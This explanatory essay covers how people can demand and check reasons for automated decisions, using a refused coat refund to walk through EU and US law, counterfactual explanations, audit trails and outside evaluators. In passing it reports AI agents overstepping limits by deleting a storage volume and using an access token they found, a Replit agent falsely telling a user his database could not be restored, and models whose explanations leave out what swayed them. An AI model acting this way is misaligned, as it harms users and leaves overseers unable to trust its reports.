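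The reasons people give are often wrong, too. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, none mentioned its position. Similarly, in the hint experiments on AI models, a cue changed the models' answers but was missing from their explanations. A clerk might also have refused the coat refund because they disliked the customer's tone, but cited the policy.

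Robodebt partly supports the objection, since human officials kept the scheme hidden. It also supports the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend. Recipients did not need to see the program's code. If they had been told "We assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight," anyone with uneven earnings could have seen the mistake immediately.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard for certain situations, and the cases above suggest several reasons for one, including scale. A recruiter with a hidden prejudice can turn an applicant away from one company, but the applicant can try another where somebody else decides. When employers share a screening system, the applicant loses that second chance, so an error in the system does more harm and justifies more effort to find it. This argument would apply equally to one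 person who decided for every employer, but few people have that much reach.

People also know from long experience that a tired clerk gets careless and a flattered one gets generous, and organisations have built their checks around such failings. Few would expect a programmer with a login problem to delete a storage volume without asking what was on it. Abdelwahab adds that people who realise they have made a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to carry on. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, but the accounting agent's 15,000 calls fit that pattern. It makes sense to ask for more evidence before relying on a system whose errors are harder to predict.

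Another reply is that machines can be tested in ways that people cannot. A company that has kept the data and the same version of the model can run an AI service on the same case a hundred times, leave out one fact and compare the results, whereas a clerk would remember the case from the first time. Demanding such tests of a machine is not unfair merely because a person could not undergo them. Zerilli and colleagues could answer that the tests cost money, and that a company might go back to clerks who are more biased but face fewer demands. That would be a bad result, and it is a good reason to demand more of machines than of people only where the stakes or the number of cases is high.

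The objection is therefore a good argument against having to explain every weight in a model, but it does not excuse giving no reason. The shop's two-line email does not meet even the standard we set for people, because a clerk who refused a refund on the twelfth day of a thirty-day refund period would have to tell the manager why.

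## What does the law entitle people to be told?

Whether a customer has a legal right to demand a company's reasons for a decision depends on where the customer lives, what the decision was about and whether a person took part in it. The European Union's rules go further than most. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost everything a company does with information about an identifiable person, whether or not the company uses AI.

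### Two articles of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

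Article 15 lets people ask a company for the data it holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask whether it makes automated decisions of this kind about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies must also give this information unprompted around the time they obtain the data, usually in a privacy notice. The coat customer might therefore have received it when placing the order, and these articles don't require the shop to repeat it in the refusal.

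Scholars soon disagreed about whether this gives people a right to have a particular decision explained. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, and recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves. They argued that the binding articles promise only a general description of the system, which a company could write before making any decisions. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest a decision. The coat customer would learn that the shop uses fraud scores under Wachter and her colleagues' reading, but might learn about the disputed card payment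 under Selbst and Powles's.

### When a score is already a decision

The first of the two leading cases concerned SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

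In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU had to determine whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22. The article applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score affected OQ significantly even though SCHUFA had not refused her a loan.

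The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because banks generally do not know how a score was produced. The customer with the coat is in the same position between the shop and the fraud-scoring company. The Court avoided this result by treating the score itself as a decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

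The Court reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. A company therefore may not produce such scores unless an exception applies. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then went back to the German court to decide whether national law provided an exception.

The ruling's reach is less clear. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. If lenders treated a score as one consideration among many, producing it might not count as a decision. The Court did not say how often a company must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it.

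### What a company has to explain

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When the data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, the agency went to court and cited trade secrets. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the decision to refuse her.

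The court in Vienna consulted an expert, who said the information CK would need included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result in their own case. This settles the old dispute largely in favour of Selbst and Powles, and for a similar reason, which is that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand what led to it. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied,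 so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

A complex formula fails this test because most people could not understand it, and a detailed description of every step fails because it is not concise. The simple three-factor credit formula might pass because an applicant can redo the sum, but a printout of a neural network's weights or the refund agent's complete trace would not. The Court held, however, that complexity does not relieve a company of the duty to explain.

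The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. If $f(x)$ is the fraud score for the customer's data $x$, and the shop refuses refunds above 0.75, a counterfactual is any changed set of data $x'$ for which

$$f(x) > 0.75 \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \le 0.75.$$

A company can find a counterfactual by changing the input and running the system again, without understanding how the model works internally. But there is usually more than one. Suppose the coat customer's score would have been 0.62 without the disputed card payment, and 0.73 with one earlier refund instead of three. Either change would have led to a refund. A company that mentioned only the earlier refunds would be telling the truth, but the customer would not learn that somebody else's payment dispute was in their file.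 The judgment doesn't settle which counterfactual a company must choose.

A company can no longer refuse access just by claiming a trade secret. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to data about other people, such as the previous tenant who had disputed the payment.

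This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves the person dependent on somebody else to check the explanation. The Vienna court had thought that CK would need the expert's full list to check whether the explanation was true. Under the ruling, she gets a short explanation she can understand, and an official may have to check it against material she never sees.

### The coat under the two judgments

Under its original rule, the shop refuses every refund when the fraud score is above 0.75, and no clerk takes part. Its refusals therefore depend on the score even more closely than the banks' refusals depended on SCHUFA's scores. If the refusal is serious enough, both the shop and the fraud-scoring company have made a decision under Article 22, and both owe the customer an explanation.

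It is hard to say whether the effect is serious enough. Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention, and losing 120 euros looks minor next to losing a job. But CK's phone contract would have cost 120 euros a year, the same as the coat. This supports the customer only weakly, because the Court was not asked how serious an effect must be, and being unable to get a phone contract can matter more than its price.

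The customer has a better argument that the refusal has "legal effects", because it denies them money that they can claim. The shop's policy promises refunds within 30 days. The customer's strongest right, which has nothing to do with AI, comes from EU consumer law. It lets people withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and the coat had arrived only 12 days earlier. If the email made clear that the customer was withdrawing from the purchase, the shop owed the refund whatever the fraud score was. After the fourteenth day, the customer could rely only on the shop's policy, and neither judgment settles whether refusing such a claim counts as a legal effect.

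If Article 22 applies, the shop also needs one of the exceptions. It would probably argue that automatic refusals are necessary for its contracts with customers. That argument is hard to defend for a small shop, where a clerk could check each case, and somewhat easier for one that refuses ten thousand refunds a month. Under Recital 71, a law may authorise automated decisions to prevent fraud, but a shop cannot declare its own fraud checks exempt.

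Even if Article 22 does not apply, the customer can use the ordinary right of access to ask any company for a copy of their data, the source of any data that came from elsewhere, and the recipients. The company normally has a month to answer. If asked, the shop should disclose the score of 0.81 and where it came from, and the scoring company should disclose the payment record and the data broker. The customer could not demand an explanation of how that record produced the score, but they may not need one, because the GDPR also lets people have incorrect data about them corrected.

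### The AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties specific to AI systems. Most of the relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that can fall into this category, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law's official text, attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready in time. The law entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the high-risk rules were due to start.

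| Article | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them | Postponed to the same date |
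| 50(1) | Providers must design AI systems that interact with people so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Providers must mark AI-generated text, sound, images and video in a form that machines can read | Applies since 2 August 2026, or since 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| 86 | Deployers must, on request, explain the role of a high-risk system in a decision and the decision's main elements | Not expressly postponed, but depends on rules that were |

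It is unclear whether Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, applies yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for companies, explains that whatever the Omnibus did not push back began to apply on 2 August. Read literally, this means the right already applies. But the rules that define high-risk systems are in section 1, so a company could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for the right to apply to. That argument seems fairly strong, and people who want an explanation before then are safer relying on the GDPR.

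Article 86 would not help with the coat in any case. Annex III does not cover shop refunds, and its entry on credit scoring expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Article 86 will therefore be available to someone refused a bank loan because of a low credit score, but not to someone refused a shop refund because of a high fraud score.

In the coat example, the agent that reads and answers the customer's email is almost certainly interacting with a person, and nothing in its two-line reply makes it obvious that a program wrote it. Under Article 50(1), a customer in the EU should now learn this. An operator that told its agent "Never say you are AI", the instruction that stopped most models from disclosing this in the *RealityTest* experiment, would probably be helping to break the law unless customers learned it some other way. The marking duty in Article 50(2) helps the customer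 much less, because a mark that only machines can read is easy to overlook in an email.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend the GDPR, but a second proposal, which the European Commission presented in November 2025, would do so. According to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), it would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision, which would make the shop's argument about necessity much easier to win.

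As of December 2026, this proposal is not law, and Article 22 still reads as it did when the Court decided both cases. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* does not mention Article 22 among the position's main points. Talks on a final text can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects Parliament to have one in February.

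### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but its credit law is older and in some ways more practical. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons, or tell them they can ask for the reasons. "You failed to reach the required score" does not count as a reason under the Act's regulations, so the lender has to name what lowered the score, such as missed payments. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so a lender still has to give reasons if an employee signs the refusal.

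Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, if a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, the refusal must name the agency that supplied the report, and the person can then get the report and dispute errors. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the coat customer has to ask the shop where the score came from. The Act would cover the coat refund only if the fraud score legally counted as a consumer report, and the separate credit law does not apply because a refund is not credit. No general federal rule gives rejected job applicants a right to reasons either, so someone in Derek Mobley's position may have to sue to find out why.

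Some states, including California, go further. Regulations that California adopted in 2025 cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care, but not refunds, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses must tell people before using such a system, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how the system worked and how the business used its output in their case. Businesses that already use these systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply, which means many Californians cannot yet rely on these rights.

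Colorado's rules have been less stable. In 2024, the state passed a broad AI law that would require companies to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, identify the kinds and sources of data used, and let people correct errors and appeal. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they argued over how to rewrite it. The 2024 text is therefore a poor guide to what people in Colorado can demand at the end of 2026.

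The United Kingdom kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since moved toward the Commission's proposal. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. They generally permit significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, with tighter limits when a company uses sensitive data such as health records. The company must give people information about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. British courts may take the EU Court's two judgments into account but do not have to follow them. A British customer would face the same uncertainty over whether refusing to refund a coat counts as a significant decision.

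### Where the law fits badly

The SCHUFA ruling works best when one score determines the outcome. Suppose the shop's agent instead weighs scores from three companies along with the order history, and no single score is decisive. Then none of the companies has clearly made a decision. The shop has, but it cannot explain the scores, so the gap that the Court closed in 2023 reopens. Agents that can call many services make this arrangement easy to build. The customer could still use the ordinary right of access, one company at a time. If the shop, a scoring company and the data broker each take the usual month, the customer needs three months to trace a single record.

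Going to court takes far longer. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough to CK, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her.

A company can also add a human who approves everything. Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so the shop might have a clerk confirm each refusal. A clerk who confirms 600 in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. Under guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2018, the clerk's review would count as human involvement only if the clerk had the authority and competence to change the result and actually considered the case. California's regulations contain a similar test. But the customer can't see what the clerk did, and even the shop's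 statistics may not show it, because a rate of one overturned refusal in a thousand could mean either that the system is very accurate or that the clerks aren't reading the cases.

The SCHUFA ruling offers a way around this problem. If clerks follow a score in almost all cases, producing the score is itself the decision, however carefully they read. Article 86 of the AI Act avoids the problem more directly, because it covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output even when a human makes the final choice.

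The hardest case is when a company does not know how its own system reached a decision. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", but nobody can yet reliably identify these in a large neural network, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what mattered. Counterfactuals, which show how different inputs would have changed the decision, help if the company has kept the data and the same version of the model. If it has not, the ruling implies that it should not use the system for such decisions, since complexity does not excuse it from explaining them. Some developers would object that this rules out systems that make fewer mistakes than the people they replace.

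A company under pressure to answer may send an explanation that is plausible but wrong. CK had reason to doubt hers because it described good credit, while the phone company was refusing her for bad credit. If the agency had sent an equally inaccurate explanation that matched the refusal, she would have had no reason to question it.

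## What would let people check a decision made without them?

Most people who get a false explanation have nothing to compare it with. They need a reason they can test, a record they can inspect, or someone with better access who will check for them. Which of these helps depends on whether the decision is opaque because of secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, a model nobody can interpret, or knowledge scattered across companies.

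### Reasons a customer can test

A counterfactual explanation says what would have changed a decision. For the coat, it could be "With a fraud score of 0.75 or less, we would have paid the refund." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes such explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and change future ones. The explanation for the coat is easy to understand, but it gives the customer little to contest and nothing to change, because they don't know what raises a fraud score.

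A more useful explanation would concern the data behind the score, and only the fraud-scoring company could produce it, by rerunning its model with changed data. Since many different changes would bring the score below the limit, software usually looks for the smallest one. A common way to measure the size of a change is

$$d(x,x') = \sum_j \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{s_j},$$

where $x_j$ is the customer's value for factor $j$, $x'_j$ is the changed value and $s_j$ is how much that factor typically varies between customers.

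This choice can hide the factor that matters most. In the coat example, the decision would have been different if the customer had had one earlier refund instead of three, or if they had had no disputed card payment. Suppose the number of refunds typically varies by 1, and the number of disputed payments, which are rare, by 0.2. Two fewer refunds then count as a change of 2/1 = 2, and removing the dispute counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The software would therefore mention only the refunds, the smaller change. A company could avoid this by listing every factor that could have changed the outcome on its own, although the letter would be longer.

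The customer can't run the model to check a claim like "The score would have been 0.62 without this record," but a regulator could. Such a claim is much easier to check than a general statement that the company considered the order history, because it is precise about what the program does.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge the tone of beer and book reviews and to answer questions from a law-school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the participants gave them recommendations, and some participants also saw explanations. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Earlier studies had found that explanations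 helped only when the AI alone did better than both the person and the team, in which case people improve simply by agreeing with the AI more often.

An invented example shows how a shop could miss the problem. An AI makes yes-or-no decisions and is right in 80% of cases. Without explanations, the clerks who review them accept 90% of the right decisions and overturn 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right ones but overturn only 20% of the wrong ones. The share of correct final decisions is the same:

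$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.80$$

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.80$$

A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would see no change, although the clerks now caught half as many of the AI's mistakes.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, argues more hopefully that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort, and that they check when the effort seems worthwhile. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How often they followed wrong advice depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were, and on how much money they could earn.

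The two papers are compatible if many of the explanations that Bansal and colleagues used were hard to check. On this view, a good explanation makes mistakes easy to find. One sentence about averaging would have done this for Robodebt recipients, but a list of twenty factors with their Shapley values probably would not.

Reasoning text seems to have the same weakness as other explanations. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of reasoning, some with planted errors, and asked whether they noticed a flaw, agreed with the answer and trusted the model. People who agreed and trusted more noticed fewer errors. Participants rarely noticed omissions, perhaps because readers fill in missing steps themselves. Detection rates stayed stable when the researchers excluded fast responses, so hurrying does not explain the results. Because the study did not control who noticed errors, it cannot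 show whether trust made people less careful or whether they kept their trust because they noticed nothing wrong.

This matters for the refund agent because its reasoning text is more likely to leave out the note about the customer's rudeness than to say something false about it. The customer might still judge the text better than the participants did, because someone who has lost 120 euros already disagrees with the answer and has a motive to look for the flaw. Most experiments test people with no stake in the decision.

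Software could help people find errors in a model's reasoning text. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that looks for such errors and lets a person examine them. To design it, the researchers surveyed nine users, who had to understand an example, find its wrong steps and work out their causes. Eight said they sometimes or often reviewed reasoning text, but the researchers had sought out people who knew these models well, so we can infer little about how many shop customers would read such text if they got it.

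### Records of what the service did

An explanation written after the decision can be wrong, so it helps to have a record from the time. In the coat example, a good trace might look like this:

| Time | Event | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Email arrives | The request, the version of the shop's instructions and the version of the model |
| 09:14:06 | Tool call: order record | One coat, 120 euros, delivered twelve days ago |
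| 09:14:11 | Tool call: returns policy | Refunds within thirty days |
| 09:14:17 | Tool call: fraud score | The four facts sent, and the score of 0.81 that came back |
| 09:14:24 | Tool call: send email | Encrypted reasoning, and the two-line refusal |
| 09:14:27 | Run ends | No tool call, and no approval by a person |

The trace shows what the agent did but not why. It includes the 0.81 but not the disputed payment that led to it, and the shop cannot read the encrypted reasoning without the provider's help. But the shop can use the versions listed in the first row to rerun the case without the note about rudeness, as long as that version of the model is still available.

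The scoring company has its own records, and somebody has to work out which of them belong to this case. A shared identifier solves that problem. Under Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, the shop's software adds a line such as this to its request:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e09b4a2d85f3366e0b91d47fa2c58-a41f0c77d93b2e65-01
```

The long number identifies the whole case, and the shorter one identifies the step that sent the request. If the scoring company stores the long number and passes it to the data broker, all three companies can find their part of the case later. The shop could print the number in its refusal so that the customer could quote it when asking the other two companies for their data. A new number for each case would prevent the companies from using it to track the customer across purchases. But a company could still discard its records or refuse to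 hand them over.

A company that keeps records can also change them. Hash chains make this visible. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash under a good function. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

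$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the $i$-th record, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two pieces of data together.

Suppose a manager changes "twelve days ago" to "forty days ago" in the second record after the customer complains. The second hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A manager who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so a copy of the last hash has to be stored outside the log before the change. The shop could include it in the refusal email as 64 characters of text. Months later, an inspector could compare the customer's copy with the shop's log.

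A hash chain protects records only from later changes. If one had recorded what Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin, it would have preserved the agent's false claim that he could not restore his database.

Another gap concerns who sent a request. When an agent contacts a website, the connection usually proves the website's identity to the agent but not the reverse, and several of the products in the AI Agent Index identify themselves as an ordinary browser. A signed request closes this gap in four steps:

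1. The agent's company creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it publishes.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature over the request's address, time and content.
3. The receiving service fetches the public key and checks the signature against the request.
4. If they match, somebody with the private key sent the request, and nobody has altered the signed parts since.

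The access token that the PocketOS agent found worked like a password, so no one could tell from the record who had used it. When a request is signed with a private key, the key itself is never sent, which makes it harder to steal. But an agent could still find a carelessly stored key, just as the PocketOS agent found the token. A signature also identifies only the key's owner, so it does not show whose task the agent was doing or whether a person had approved it.

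### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use interpretable models, whose calculations a person can follow directly, instead of seeking better explanations of opaque ones. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be as complex as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases. If it matches in 90% of cases, one person in ten gets a false account and cannot tell that it is false.

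Her examples include a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will face another arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from a Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that uses many more factors. The list may be unfair, since it counts being a young man against a defendant, but the defendant's lawyer can see that and object to it.

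In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson doubt that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. They say most people never try to build an interpretable alternative. If so, those people can't know how much accuracy they would lose by using one. One example is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the official air quality index with another company's proprietary model. The model rated the air as good in places where other measures showed danger. An interpretable model could also have been wrong, but outsiders could have seen which measurements it used.

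Evidence from other researchers partly supports Rudin on accuracy. In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 medical studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors and turns the sum into a probability. Machine learning had no advantage on average in the comparisons with a low risk of bias, and came out ahead only in those with a high risk. The review is several years old and covers only medical predictions, which often use a modest number of measurements per patient, unlike reading a customer's email or recognising a face, which no short formula can do.

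The refund service could use a language model to read the email and find the order, and a readable formula to calculate the fraud score from the order history. This might be worthwhile even if the formula made slightly more mistakes than a neural network. For example, the neural network might wrongly flag 200 of 10,000 customers as fraudsters, and the formula 230. If nobody can dispute the network's score, but a quarter of the 230 can show what went wrong in theirs, the network leaves 200 mistakes uncorrected and the formula about 172. This comparison leaves out the fraudsters who would get past each system, which a shop would also want to count.

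A simple model also helps nobody who isn't allowed to see it. Robodebt's rule took one division, and it still ran for four years.

### Reviewers who approve too easily

Most people would rather have somebody competent check a decision than check it themselves. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions after the AI issues them, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

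The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and makes clear that the state does not endorse the product. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. It may share patient data, without names, with state-vetted auditors. So a patient who can't judge a prescription has a doctor and possibly an auditor to check it, and the company could lose money if it causes harm.

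How much the early stages can prove is a matter of arithmetic. If the AI makes a mistake with probability $e$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 100 patients, this is about 3%, and for 500 it is about 0.6%. Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, started more cautiously. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. A perfect record would put the limit at 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250. The extra caution is sensible because those drugs treat conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, where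 a mistake can do more harm than prescribing the wrong acne cream.

These figures hold only if the doctor notices every mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues call overreliance the most frequent error in studies of people deciding with AI, and expertise only partly prevents it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI. The most experienced readers were right in 82% of cases when the suggestion was right, but in only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. If Utah's reviewers caught only 40% of mistakes, they could find none in 100 patients even if the error rate were about 7%.

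A company can measure how careful its reviewers are by adding cases with known mistakes to their queue, as airports test screeners by adding fake images of weapons to luggage scans. It can also have reviewers write down their own decision before they see the AI's. Both methods take time, and a company that added reviewers mainly to satisfy a regulator may not want to know how careful they are.

Weekly samples work best against persistent faults. If 1% of decisions are wrong and a reviewer examines 20 a week, the chance of finding at least one mistake is about 18% in the first week and 87% within ten weeks. Such checks would be a great improvement on Robodebt, provided the reviewers didn't apply the same wrong rule as the system. Sampling does little for people whose cases are never selected.

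Refunds are harder to review than acne treatments in one respect, because a patient whose skin gets worse will probably come back, while the shop may never learn that it refused an honest customer. A clerk who only compares 0.81 with 0.75 will confirm every refusal. To learn more, the clerk would have to phone some of the customers or ask the scoring company what the score was based on.

### Inspectors inside the AI companies

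Providers keep their models' full reasoning text and training details private, so only people they give access to can check their claims about those models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get employee-like access. Six of them now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports. However, it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

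This is stronger than the earlier arrangement, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks using only that document. Anthropic had the right to block their paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but removed nothing from it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the conclusions. A second opinion would be especially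 useful here because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower.

| Evaluators | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, similar to employees | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
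| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what its staff said unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their full reasoning text | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain the limits of its work in public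 as essential. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that conversations matter because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, which seems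 right given the published terms.

These inspectors study whether models deceive their developers, evade monitoring or speed up research, and none of them will look at a refused refund. But their access undercuts one excuse for secrecy in the case of the coat. If Transluce can read OpenAI's full reasoning text under a confidentiality agreement, a consumer regulator could read the few paragraphs behind a disputed refusal on similar terms. The regulator would also need access to the scoring company, because an inspector inside one company sees only that company's part of the chain.

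### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Secrecy | Lack of technical knowledge | Unreadable model | Knowledge scattered across companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Reveals a reason, which the company may choose | Helps a great deal | Shows what would change the result, but not the mechanism | Each company can explain only its own step |
| Reasoning text | Helps only if the provider releases it | Easy to read, but readers miss omissions | Gives an incomplete account | No help |
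| Trace with a shared identifier | Helps only those who may see it | Little help | Allows reruns, but does not explain the model | Helps a great deal if every company keeps its part |
| Hash chain | Reveals later changes, not the contents | No help | No help | Lets companies check that records are unchanged |
| Signed request | Reveals which company's agent acted | No help | No help | Shows who sent what to whom |
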